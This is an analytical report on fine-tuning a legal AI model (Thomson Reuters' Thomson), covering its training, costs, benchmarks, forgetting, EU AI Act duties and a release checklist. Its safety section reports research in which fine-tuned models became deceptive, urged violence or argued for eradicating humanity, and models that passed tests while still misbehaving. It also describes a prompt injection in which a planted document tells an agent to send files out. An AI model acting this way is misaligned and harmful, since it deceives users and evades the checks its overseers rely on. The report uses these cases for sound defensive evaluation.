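Therefore $v^{\top}W' = (1-\lambda)\,v^{\top}W$, so the edit removes a share $\lambda$ of the matrix's output along *v*. Many vectors *b* meet this condition, and the researchers chose one that puts most of the change where the model's predictions are least sensitive to it. They then trained the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that better fitted a published set of principles.

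This took about 210 chip-hours and raised the neutrality score from 51.5 to 85.3, but the model's score on Harvey's LAB fell from 70.6 to 56.3. Scores on the general tests that the team used to monitor the edit had changed by less than a point, perhaps because the team ran those tests without the model's reasoning mode. An organisation that makes such an edit should rerun its own long tasks immediately afterwards.

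### Continued pre-training

Continued pre-training trains the model to predict the next token, as in the first training run. The team and the data company DatologyAI selected 200 billion tokens from more than 19 trillion of public and company text. Filters removed broken and repetitive documents, as well as text that overlapped with the tests. The final mixture had three roughly equal parts: documents from the company's archive, synthetic rewrites of such documents, and general text to protect existing abilities. The general text included web pages, mathematics, code and several languages.

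The rewrites bring dense documents closer to teaching material. One court opinion on whether prisoners can challenge a transfer became a short lesson covering the legal questions and the court's reasoning, followby review questions with answers. This format resembles post-training data, so training a finished model on it should disturb the model less than training on raw text. But a model that rewrites documents can also add errors, which the team aims to reduce in the next version.

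After training, the team averaged the new weights with the old ones:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-m)\,W_{\text{before}} + m\,W_{\text{after}}.$$

With *m* = 0.1, the merged model keeps a tenth of the change in each weight. The team varied *m*, the learning rate and the number of tokens, and found that training hard and then keeping a small part of the change worked better than training gently. After the same post-training, models that had been trained hard and merged beat models not trained on the domain text, on both domain and general tests. This is the best evidence that the archive text helped. However, Chen and colleagues report the comparison in standardised units, so it does not show how many points of Thomson's final scores came from this stage.

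### Preference pairs and training with search tools

In place of supervised fine-tuning, the team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same question *x*. If $y_w$ is the better answer and $y_l$ the worse, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w), \qquad h(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

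Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $h(y)$ measures, per token, how much more probable an answer has become since the stage began. The first term falls as the gap between the better and worse answers widens. This can happen even when both become less probable, if the worse one drops faster. The second term, the ordinary supervised loss, is there to keep the better answer probable.

Many of the pairs came from the archive and did not require a lawyer to write an answer. A model wrote a question that a document answers, several models answered it, and a judge with access to the document chose the better and worse answers.

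A second round of DPO aimed to make the model search before answering. Given search tools and a research question about the news, the original Qwen answered on its first turn without searching 81% of the time, and these answers typically cited seven invented web addresses. The first round had already reduced the rate to 14%. For the second, the team paired answers written without searching with responses that began by searching.

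The team then used reinforcement learning, first on single steps and then on whole research tasks with the company's own legal search tools. The production harness divides research among a planner, several researchers and a reporter, so a grade for the final report does not show which of them made a mistake. For whole tasks, the team therefore trained a single agent to do everything. When the team put a model trained this way back into the production harness, its factuality score rose from 0.62 to 0.80 and its completeness score from 0.71 to 0.79, on 45 questions. The single-step training may have helped, because its examples came from the production harness.

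As part of the reward, a program checked whether each cited authority existed, and a judge model compared each claim with its source. A supported claim scored 1, a partly supported one 0.5, an uncited one 0.1 and a contradicted one 0. In a smaller version of Thomson, the share of directly supported claims rose from 47% to 65% during the first stage of this training, and the share of uncited claims fell from 13% to about 1%. The share of claims contradicted by their own sources hardly changed.

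### What it cost

| Stage of the final run | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 36,300 | 41% |
| Preference training | 1,000 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning on single steps | 15,400 | 17% |
| Reinforcement learning on whole tasks | 35,100 | 40% |

The run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000, at about $5 per chip-hour. The team had no more than three dozen engineers and scientists and never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips.

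The whole programme cost about $40 million, roughly 90 times as much as the final run. This covers staff, experts, outside partners and all the experiments, and most of it went on research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. Expert time is hard to reduce. Kardos-Nyheim describes senior lawyers working full-time for months on rubrics, and lawyers spending thousands of hours choosing between answers. Even then, experts disagree. In one study Kardos-Nyheim cites, three legal experts marked the same answers out of ten, and their marks differed by nearly two points on average.

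### How much better the model became

Thomson Reuters ran every model with the same harness and prompts. The table shows the main averages and the categories that matter most for interpreting them.

| | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 77.2 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 78.1 |
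| Harvey's LAB | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 84.6 |
| Long context | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | 82.8 | 91.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 | 56.0 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 | 78.2 | 50.4 |

Two of the 24 categories, long context and political neutrality, accounted for half of the overall gain. Without them, the average improvement was 2.9 points instead of 5.5. Long context accounted for about three quarters of the net gain on general tasks, and the other eight general categories improved by only 0.9 points on average.

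The long-context gain probably has little to do with domain text, because nearly all of it had appeared by the Snowdon stage. It may not be a real improvement, since Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 73.8 on the same tests without further training. The larger model's 53.0 therefore looks more like a fault in the test run or its settings than a lack of ability.

The legal gain is more convincing because all ten legal categories improved. LAB contributed the most, rising 15.1 points. These LAB scores must be shares of criteria passed, because no model's all-pass rate is close to them. Fireworks' results showed that a model can pass about 90% of the criteria and still fail most tasks, so Thomson may complete few tasks without an error.

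Thomson's legal average matches Claude Opus 4.8's. But GLM-5.2, an open-weight general model released in June 2026, is only 0.3 points behind. A firm that had switched from Qwen to GLM-5.2 would have gained nearly as much on these tests without doing any training itself.

The fall in coding comes almost entirely from Terminal-Bench, where the score dropped from 54.0 to 48.3, a difference of about five of 89 tasks that could be chance. The fall in robustness should worry a law firm more. This category tests whether the model notices that a legal question lacks essential facts and whether it declines to build an argument on a case that courts have overruled. On the first test, Thomson improved from 52.7 to 57.9. If the category score is a plain average, the second score fell from about 81 to 63, while Opus 4.8 scored about 99 and Snowdon about 33. The decline therefore seems to have begun with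 the change of values, and later training reversed only part of it.

### Outside checks

Thomson Reuters published its first results in July. LawNext, a legal technology news site, pointed out that the company had tested its own model and that the conditions were uneven. Thomson used extra computing when answering, while GPT-5.5 ran without its reasoning mode. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, replied that the extra computing had raised Thomson's average only from 0.787 to 0.789.

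The effect on individual tests could be larger. In July, Thomson scored 35.2 on the hard legal questions in the PRBench benchmark, compared with 31.5 for Opus 4.8. The technical report gives Thomson's score with a single answer per question as 31.6, so most of its lead probably came from the extra computation.

Vals AI independently tested Thomson on *Legal Research Bench*, where agents search public case law and the web. Thomson's weighted score was 73.4%, or 78.6% with the extra computing, compared with 85.4% for Opus 4.8. Thomson therefore no longer appears to match Opus 4.8 without Thomson Reuters' archive and tests.

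### What lawyers preferred

In a blind test, 35 attorney-editors wrote 3,035 questions of the kind they would ask at work, about two thirds of them legal. For each question, they compared an answer from Thomson with one from one of five rival systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, and the rival systems could search the web.

On legal questions, the raters preferred Thomson 54–64% of the time and the rival 26–33%; the rest were ties. With about 400 legal questions per rival, this gap is too large to be due to chance. The raters found Thomson's answers more complete and more useful, but about equally sound in law. Results were closer on general questions, where raters judged GPT-5.6 Terra's answers clearly more useful than Thomson's.

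The raters were attorney-editors, a job title held by about 1,500 Thomson Reuters employees, so they probably worked for the company. They were not told which system had written each answer, but they may have guessed from citations to Westlaw. They may also have judged the answers by the same standards the company trained the model to meet.

### Would access to the archive have been enough?

Chen and colleagues call giving tools to an unchanged model a "limited" approach and argue that retraining achieves much more. The company's best-known comparison cannot support this because, as LawNext objected, it mainly tests the sources each model searched. Thomson scored 0.83 for factuality when it searched Westlaw and the company's legal guides, while two leading general models scored 0.65 and 0.68 with the open web. After that objection, Hron disclosed that four models with access to the same content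 had scored between 0.81 and 0.91 overall, with Thomson at 0.89.

A fair test of the argument would give the original Qwen the same tools as Thomson. The technical report includes this comparison for long research reports, using 53 legal, 48 tax and 100 news questions. Factuality is how far the cited sources support a research report's claims, and completeness is the share of an expert rubric that the research report covers.

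| | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal: factuality | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Legal: completeness | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Tax: factuality | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Tax: completeness | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| News: factuality | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| News: completeness | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

With the same tools, the untrained model was slightly more factual than Thomson in all three fields. Training made the reports more complete, especially in tax. Chen and colleagues emphasise that legal factuality rose from 0.71 to 0.83, but their baseline is Snowdon, so the rise only restored most of the factuality lost in the change of values. On the combined score for legal research, Thomson scored 88.9 and the original Qwen 87.3, a gap that could easily be chance on 53 questions.

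These results seem to conflict with the finding that Qwen usually failed to search on its first turn. It may have searched on later turns, or the settings may have differed. Either way, without any training, a harness could reject any answer given before a search.

Another experiment in the report also supports using cheaper methods. The team had each model write three answers and then combine them into one. This raised the original Qwen's average on four groups of tests from 65.1 to 71.2, while Thomson scored 71.9 with a single answer. The harness change therefore produced about nine tenths of the gain from training, though each answer cost roughly four times as much to produce.

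The raters' preferences suggest the opposite. On legal questions, they preferred the full Thomson system 41% of the time and the model without tools 40% of the time. The archive therefore made little difference to which answers lawyers preferred on these mostly short questions, and the quality must have come largely from the weights. But the raters never saw answers from the original Qwen, so it is unclear how much of that quality Thomson Reuters added.

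### How other companies' cases differ

Cursor also used continued pre-training for Composer 2, as did C3 AI for Narwhal. C3 AI had the stronger reason to train on its own text, because its programming language is proprietary. Much of the law, by contrast, is public. The original Qwen already answered 86.8% of questions correctly on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam, compared with 90.8% for Thomson. Harvey trained only an adapter for its legal model, Tenet.

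## Checking what fine-tuning has damaged

Thomson Reuters found its model's losses in coding and robustness because it tested the model in 24 categories. A firm that tests only its own contract reviews would miss such losses, so it needs a second set of tests for the abilities and habits that fine-tuning was not meant to change.

### Why a narrow update spreads

Fine-tuning a model to rate contract clauses can affect its output on any text, because the same matrices process every input. An adapter adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$ to a matrix's output for every input vector *x*, and training on clause ratings does nothing to make this term zero for text on other subjects.

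The loss doesn't protect other abilities either. Suppose two versions of the model predict the partners' 960 ratings equally well, but one can no longer write a spreadsheet formula. Both have the same loss, so the training algorithm gets no signal that favors the undamaged one.

### Measuring forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of abilities a model had before fine-tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compare it with what the model gained. Let $\mathcal{A}(\pi, T)$ be the accuracy of model $\pi$ on task *T*, with $\pi_0$ the model before training and $\pi_1$ the model afterwards. The gain on the target task *T* and the average drop on *M* other tasks are

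$$\text{gain} = \mathcal{A}(\pi_1, T) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_0, T), \qquad \text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\mathcal{A}(\pi_0, T'_j) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_1, T'_j)\big].$$

An average score across several tests can hide a serious loss on one of them. If four tests hold steady and a fifth falls by 20 points, the average falls by only 4, so developers should look at each test separately. But if they run 20 tests and flag every fall large enough to have only a 5% probability of occurring by chance, they will flag one on average even when nothing has changed. Rerunning the flagged tests will identify most of these false alarms.

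Developers should choose their tests before training begins. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used six public benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. *Retaining by Doing* adds two safety tests, because fine-tuning often erodes safety training. A law firm would also want to test whatever its harness relies on, such as tool calls, spreadsheets and summaries of long histories. Developers should test both the original and fine-tuned models with the settings the product will use, including any reasoning mode. Thomson Reuters left reasoning mode off in the general tests that failed to detect the damage from its change of values.

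Shenfeld and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no general tests. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers to the domain's own prompts have drifted from the original's:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}\right].$$

To estimate *D*, developers have the original model answer a few hundred domain prompts and calculate how much less probable those answers are after fine-tuning. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a curve based on *D* accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. *D* is therefore good for choosing between two adapters that do the target task equally well, but it can't show which abilities the model has lost.

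### Adapters, examples and rewards

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) made the first careful comparison of forgetting with adapters and with full fine-tuning, in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, then measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, on which random guessing would average about 0.33. After supervised training on code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 and the model with a rank-64 LoRA adapter scored 0.509, though the latter had also learned less about programming. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on code and still forgot less.

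After continued pre-training on mathematical text, however, both methods caused about the same amount of forgetting, while the fully fine-tuned model solved 29% of school maths problems and the best LoRA model solved 20%. Adapters therefore don't always offer the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. But learning less doesn't fully explain why LoRA usually forgets less, because Shuttleworth and colleagues found that it did so even when both methods fitted the new task equally well.

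How much a model forgets also depends on whether it is trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of their Qwen model with each method, using the same prompts, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The reinforcement-learning versions kept nearly all of their old scores as they improved on the new task. The supervised versions lost old abilities as they gained new ones, most steeply in mathematics. *Retaining by Doing* reports the same pattern for four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

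Both studies attribute the difference to the source of the training answers. An answer written by a person or another model may be one the original model would almost never produce, so learning it requires a large change to the model. Reinforcement learning mostly changes the probabilities of answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. In a toy image-sorting task, they worked out which correct labels required the least drift from the original model, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

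A firm can use this without running reinforcement learning. In *Retaining by Doing*, models forgot much less during supervised fine-tuning when the current model wrote fresh answers at the start of each epoch and the researchers kept the correct ones. Answers collected only once, from the original model, were not enough. For clause ratings, the model would answer the training questions before each epoch, and the developers would keep the answers that agreed with the partners. Like reinforcement learning, this method cannot teach a judgement the model never makes, so the firm may still have to train on the partners' own answers for the Pinnacle clause and accept more forgetting.

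The evidence comes from small models and tasks whose answers a program can check. A model could drift further in a reinforcement-learning run as long as Harvey's, and learning to score well on the rubric without doing better work is a different kind of damage.

### Remedies and what they cost

The usual remedies limit how far the model moves, so most of them also limit what it learns.

| Remedy | Evidence that it helps | Cost to the target task |
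|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Less forgetting at 0.00001 than at 0.0001 in *Retaining by Doing* | The model never reached the same target score, even with more epochs |
| Penalty for drift | About 4 points of old-task accuracy saved | Less learning, or slower learning |
| General data in the training mix | Mixed results at Thomson Reuters | Less domain text for the same computing |
| Shrinking the change after training | Thomson did best when it kept a tenth of a large change | Some of the new ability goes too |
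| Applying the adapter only where needed | Follows from how adapters work | None, if the harness switches correctly |

The drift penalty in the table comes from *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025). In its simplest form, the method adds $\lambda\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\Delta W$ is the adapter's change to the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The full method uses a sample of general data to estimate which changes would most harm old abilities, and penalises those more heavily. A broader sample gave better protection. In reinforcement learning, *Retaining by Doing* found a similar balance of gain and drop with and without a drift penalty, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

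Mixing general data into the fine-tuning data does not reliably protect a model's general abilities. It failed to do so when Thomson Reuters tried supervised fine-tuning, so a firm should test whether its own mixture works.

Developers can shrink an adapter's effect without retraining by multiplying *BA* by a number between 0 and 1 and testing a few values. Using the adapter only for ratings is an even simpler fix for the Pinnacle problem. Such selective use isn't possible for a model like Tenet, whose adapter has to work at every step of a task.

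### Weakened refusals and emergent misalignment

Providers train general models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can accidentally undo some of that training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 onwards, including a study by Qi and colleagues, in which fine-tuned models became less likely to refuse requests they had previously declined. A small set of examples could cause this, even when the examples were harmless and the developers trained only an adapter.

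In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Unlike weakened refusals, which matter when a user asks for something harmful, it can produce harmful answers to innocent questions.

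Domingues and colleagues measured the effect in eight open-weight models. They trained a rank-32 adapter for each model on each of 13 datasets that earlier work suggested would cause it, such as insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They then tested eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 prompts, leaving out prompts on the subject of the training data. If a model shows a behaviour in a share $r_0$ of its answers before training and $r_1$ afterwards, the shift is

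$$\Delta = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{1 - r_0}.$$

A rise from 20% to 60% is therefore a shift of 0.5. The table gives averages over the datasets. The last column is the change in the average score on three tests, covering school science, arithmetic and instruction following.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
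| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Larger models were not consistently safer. The two newest models did best, but Gemma-4-31B still became much more deceptive. Models already scored 46–70% on deception before training. If Gemma-4-31B started at 50%, its score would have risen by about 21 percentage points. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, because a less competent model also gives more wrong answers.

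Qwen3.8-27B may have seemed immune because of how it was fine-tuned. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and the adapter did not change the corresponding part of the other 48, so a different kind of fine-tuning might affect the model more. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

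A handful of alarming questions is a poor safety test because it can miss other changes in a model's behaviour. Many earlier studies relied on the same eight questions. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those questions, on average, yet they shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

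### Causes and repair

Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona already in the model. Others point to the intent that the examples imply, or to the training process. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activations on the test prompts before narrow training could predict how well it would behave on them afterwards. Some of the vulnerability therefore seems to lie in the starting model. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong run that behaved better overall at a similar or lower training loss.

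Early reports suggested that a little training on good examples quickly repairs the damage. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length. Domingues and colleagues cite other work in which a remedy only hid the problem. The models passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained a particular kind of context.

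The safer repair is to discard the adapter, find the bad examples and train again from the original weights. Because LoRA leaves those weights unchanged, this takes one training run.

### How often ordinary data causes harm

A firm's contract ratings are very different from a collection of insecure code. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, and the average shift was close to zero. This is the best evidence that ordinary domain tuning is mostly harmless, because it separates the effect of training on a subject from the effect of training on bad answers about it. Thomson's results also support this, because its average score across general categories, excluding long context, rose slightly, though some scores fell.

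The result has limits. The experiment compares bad answers with good ones but doesn't show what share of bad answers would be enough to do harm, and a firm's data usually contains some mistakes. Domingues and colleagues also cite studies in which individually innocuous data, such as answers expressing unusual aesthetic preferences, caused emergent misalignment. Their own training was fairly gentle. Allowing for their larger scaling factor, the learning rate was roughly equivalent to 0.0001, the lowest of the three rates suggested earlier for a first adapter. The gentle training and newer models may explain why harmless data had so little effect here, although it weakened refusals in 2023.

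Serious misalignment seems unlikely in an adapter trained on ratings that a partner has checked. Forgetting is more likely, but a safety test is still worth running because it costs little compared with the training.

### What a harness can and cannot make up for

A harness can easily compensate for some losses. To make up for part of Thomson's loss in robustness, it could look up every cited case in a database and reject a memo that relies on an overruled one. It can also run calculations in code if the model's arithmetic has become worse, or send programming tasks to the original model.

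Filters work best when the fault is visible in the text. A second model can screen answers for dangerous instructions or abuse, but it will often miss a plausible false statement about a contract that isn't in its input. Filters also can't restore a lost ability. If the fine-tuned model no longer detects that a question lacks an essential fact, the harness can prompt it to check for missing facts, but that check still depends on the damaged weights.

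Permissions limit the harm a bad answer can cause. A document from the other side's data room might contain instructions for the agent to send files elsewhere, and a model with weakened safeguards may be more likely to follow them. If the harness blocks network access, the attempt fails, but the block doesn't prevent the agent from writing a misleading memo in its permitted folder.

Human reviewers can miss errors that are rare or hard to see. Suppose fine-tuning makes the model omit a relevant exception from 2% of its memos. A partner who compares 50 memos with the source documents still has a 36% chance of finding no omissions (0.98<sup>50</sup>). A partner who reads only the memos is even more likely to miss the problem, because omissions are hard to notice without the source documents.

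### Who answers for a modified model

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, and a company that modifies another's model can become the provider of the new version. The Act does not say when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give its interpretation: this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the European Commission compares the computing used for the modification with the computing used to train the original:

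$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}.$$

If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is capable enough to pose systemic risk.

A firm's adapter will fall far below these thresholds. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 960 ratings of 2,000 tokens each takes about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The lower fallback threshold is about 90,000 times that. Even Thomson probably falls short. Continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens took 41% of its chip-hours, so the whole run was roughly equivalent to training on 490 billion tokens. That would exceed a third of the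 original training only if Alibaba had trained the original model on less than about 1.5 trillion tokens, and developers of large models now typically use far more.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification. It must document the changes and the new training data, publish a summary of that data and have a copyright policy for it. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties to assess and reduce that risk. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's service, it may be unclear which of them counts as the modifier. The guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding this.

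The compute test is easy to apply, but *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) argues that it can miss modifications that use little compute but change a model's risks. The experiments on emergent misalignment support this objection, since small adapters drastically changed Ministral's behaviour. Such a change might still meet the broader test of a significant change in capabilities or systemic risk. Endal and colleagues describe the cautious approach of documenting every adaptation as if the duties applied. A firm that tests its model properly will already have most of those records.

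The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the one-third rule and notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Keeping a model in-house does not always avoid the Act's duties, because using it for internal processes essential to a service for others can count as placing it on the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

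A separate rule, with no compute threshold, covers complete AI systems in uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of such a system by selling it under its own name, modifying it substantially or giving an existing system a high-risk purpose. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that in June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

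The Commission's guidelines concern only the AI Act. A law firm that sends a client a wrong memo is still responsible to that client, no matter who is legally the model's provider.

### A release checklist

1. Keep the original weights, the adapter, the training data and all settings, and confirm that the harness can switch back to the original model.
2. Before training, choose the general tests and decide how large a fall in each would stop the release.
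3. Have an expert read the training examples, or a large sample of them, and remove wrong or harmful answers.
4. Run the original and the trained model on held-out matters and on the general tests, with the production harness and settings. Run each at least twice.
5. Compare the results test by test. If two adapters do the target task equally well, choose the one that has drifted less.
6. Test refusals in both directions. The model should decline harmful requests but still help a lawyer analyse a fraud.
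7. Test several kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, on subjects outside the training data. Put some of the prompts in the format of the training examples, in case that context triggers the behaviour. Even 300 answers without a failure leave room for a true rate of about 1%.
8. Try to make the agent break its permissions, for example with instructions hidden in a document, and check that the harness blocks the action.
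9. Record the computing used, the data sources and the intended use, and have a lawyer confirm who the provider is.
10. Start with a few users who check the output against the source documents, and widen access only if the error rate is no higher than with the original model.
11. Repeat the tests whenever the base model, the adapter or the harness changes.

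## Comparing the cost with waiting for a better general model

A firm that trains a model could instead wait for a provider's next general model, which the firm doesn't pay to develop. If that model does the work equally well, the firm has paid only for a temporary advantage. Whether the advantage was worth the money depends on how long it lasts and how many tasks the firm runs in that time.

### How general models overtook specialised ones

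*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg trained from scratch on text that was about half financial documents. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 correctly answered 76% of questions about figures in company reports, and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and organisations. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times as much computing as training BloombergGPT. The result is therefore better evidence against training a small model from scratch than against adapting a strong one.

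Medicine provided a closer test. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored about 82% when simply asked the questions. It reached 90.2% with Medprompt, a procedure that retrieves similar solved questions, has the model write out its reasoning, and takes the most common answer over several runs with the options shuffled. GPT-4 therefore needed a harness containing medical examples to beat the fine-tuned model. A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori and other colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96% without Medprompt.

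Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the usual theoretical support for waiting. Using examples from chess, Go, speech and vision, Sutton argues that building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but that search and learning eventually work better because they are general methods that can use growing computing power. This argument applies most directly to hand-written rules in a harness. It applies less directly to reinforcement learning on legal tasks, which is itself a learning method that improves with more computing. The essay gives no timetable, so a firm that needs memos this year may be right to use a method that will later become obsolete.

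Harvey (2025) reported that within a year, seven newer general models had outscored its original system on BigLaw Bench, its older set of legal tasks. Those models ran inside Harvey's system, so their scores still reflected Harvey's adaptation. But because the models now reasoned better about law, Harvey could concentrate on carrying out tasks and using a firm's own knowledge. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general models' scores on the benchmark rose from 60% for the GPT-4o generation to 90% for the GPT-5 generation.

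### Kimi's general gain and Tenet's training gain

Kimi reports that in Artificial Analysis's run of LAB, Kimi K2.6 fully passed 0% of the tasks and its successor, K3, fully passed 26.7%. Harvey spent two months training Tenet on top of K3, which added about nine points. On these figures, the new general model brought about three times as large a gain as the specialised training.

The two gains come from different test set-ups, however, which may matter a great deal. Artificial Analysis left out Harvey's document scripts and required exact filenames, so K2.6 may have failed some tasks for reasons unrelated to law. K2.6 passed 11 of 100 public LAB tasks when Fireworks ran it, while K3, the baseline for Tenet's gain, scored 10.8% in Vals AI's test. Concluding from these scores that K3 was no improvement would be just as unsafe, because the tasks and judges differed. Running K2.6 in Vals AI's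 harness would show how much a firm with a good harness gained from K3.

Other evidence suggests that much of the general gain is real. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 scored 727 Elo points more than K2.6 on a private test of office work, which on the standard Elo scale means graders would prefer K3's work about 98% of the time. K3 may also have benefited from LAB's public tasks, which Harvey had released two months earlier.

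Users also paid more for the general gain. K2.6 cost $0.75 per LAB task in Fireworks' run, while K3 cost $5.62 in Vals AI's. On the office-work test, K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

The strongest evidence for waiting is how soon general models scored higher than Tenet, which Harvey announced in August. On Vals AI's leaderboard of 19 November, seven of them scored above Tenet's 19.7%. One, Meta's Muse Ember, passed 25.0% of tasks at $0.12 per task, about a fiftieth of Tenet's cost. The scores are not directly comparable, because Tenet is not on the new leaderboard, and by then Harvey had repaired the private tasks and Vals AI had improved the harness. But those changes probably account for little of the difference, since K3's score rose only from 10.8% to 12.9%.

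### A seven-month gain

Supporters of adaptation reply that training can match many months of progress in general models, and that a firm can repeat the training. Chen and colleagues say their recipe bridges "up to seven months" of model improvements. They judge the original Qwen3.5-397B broadly comparable with the leading models of November 2025. Thomson's overall average exceeds those of Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, both released in June 2026.

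A simple calculation shows what such a gain is worth on the day the model is ready. Let *G* be the gain in months of general progress, *L* the months by which the base model trails the best closed models, and *D* the months the work takes. The adapted model's lead over the best closed model is then

$$\text{lead} = G - L - D.$$

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag of open-weight models, *L*, at about four months. Thomson's development took three months, so subtracting both from a seven-month gain would leave no lead. If the team could reuse its data and tools to finish a rerun in one month, the lead would be two months. A firm that can use only open-weight models can ignore *L*, which leaves a lead of four to six months, depending on development time.

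Seven months is also a high estimate of *G*, because the overall average includes the two categories that produced half of Thomson's gain, and the gain in one of them probably reflects a fault in the base model's test. On legal tasks alone, Thomson was only 0.3 points ahead of GLM-5.2.

### Whether the gain persists on stronger bases

Chen and colleagues applied their recipe to two base models.

| | Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.6-35B |
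|---|---|---|
| Overall average before training | 73.0 | 71.7 |
| Overall gain | 5.5 | 2.9 |
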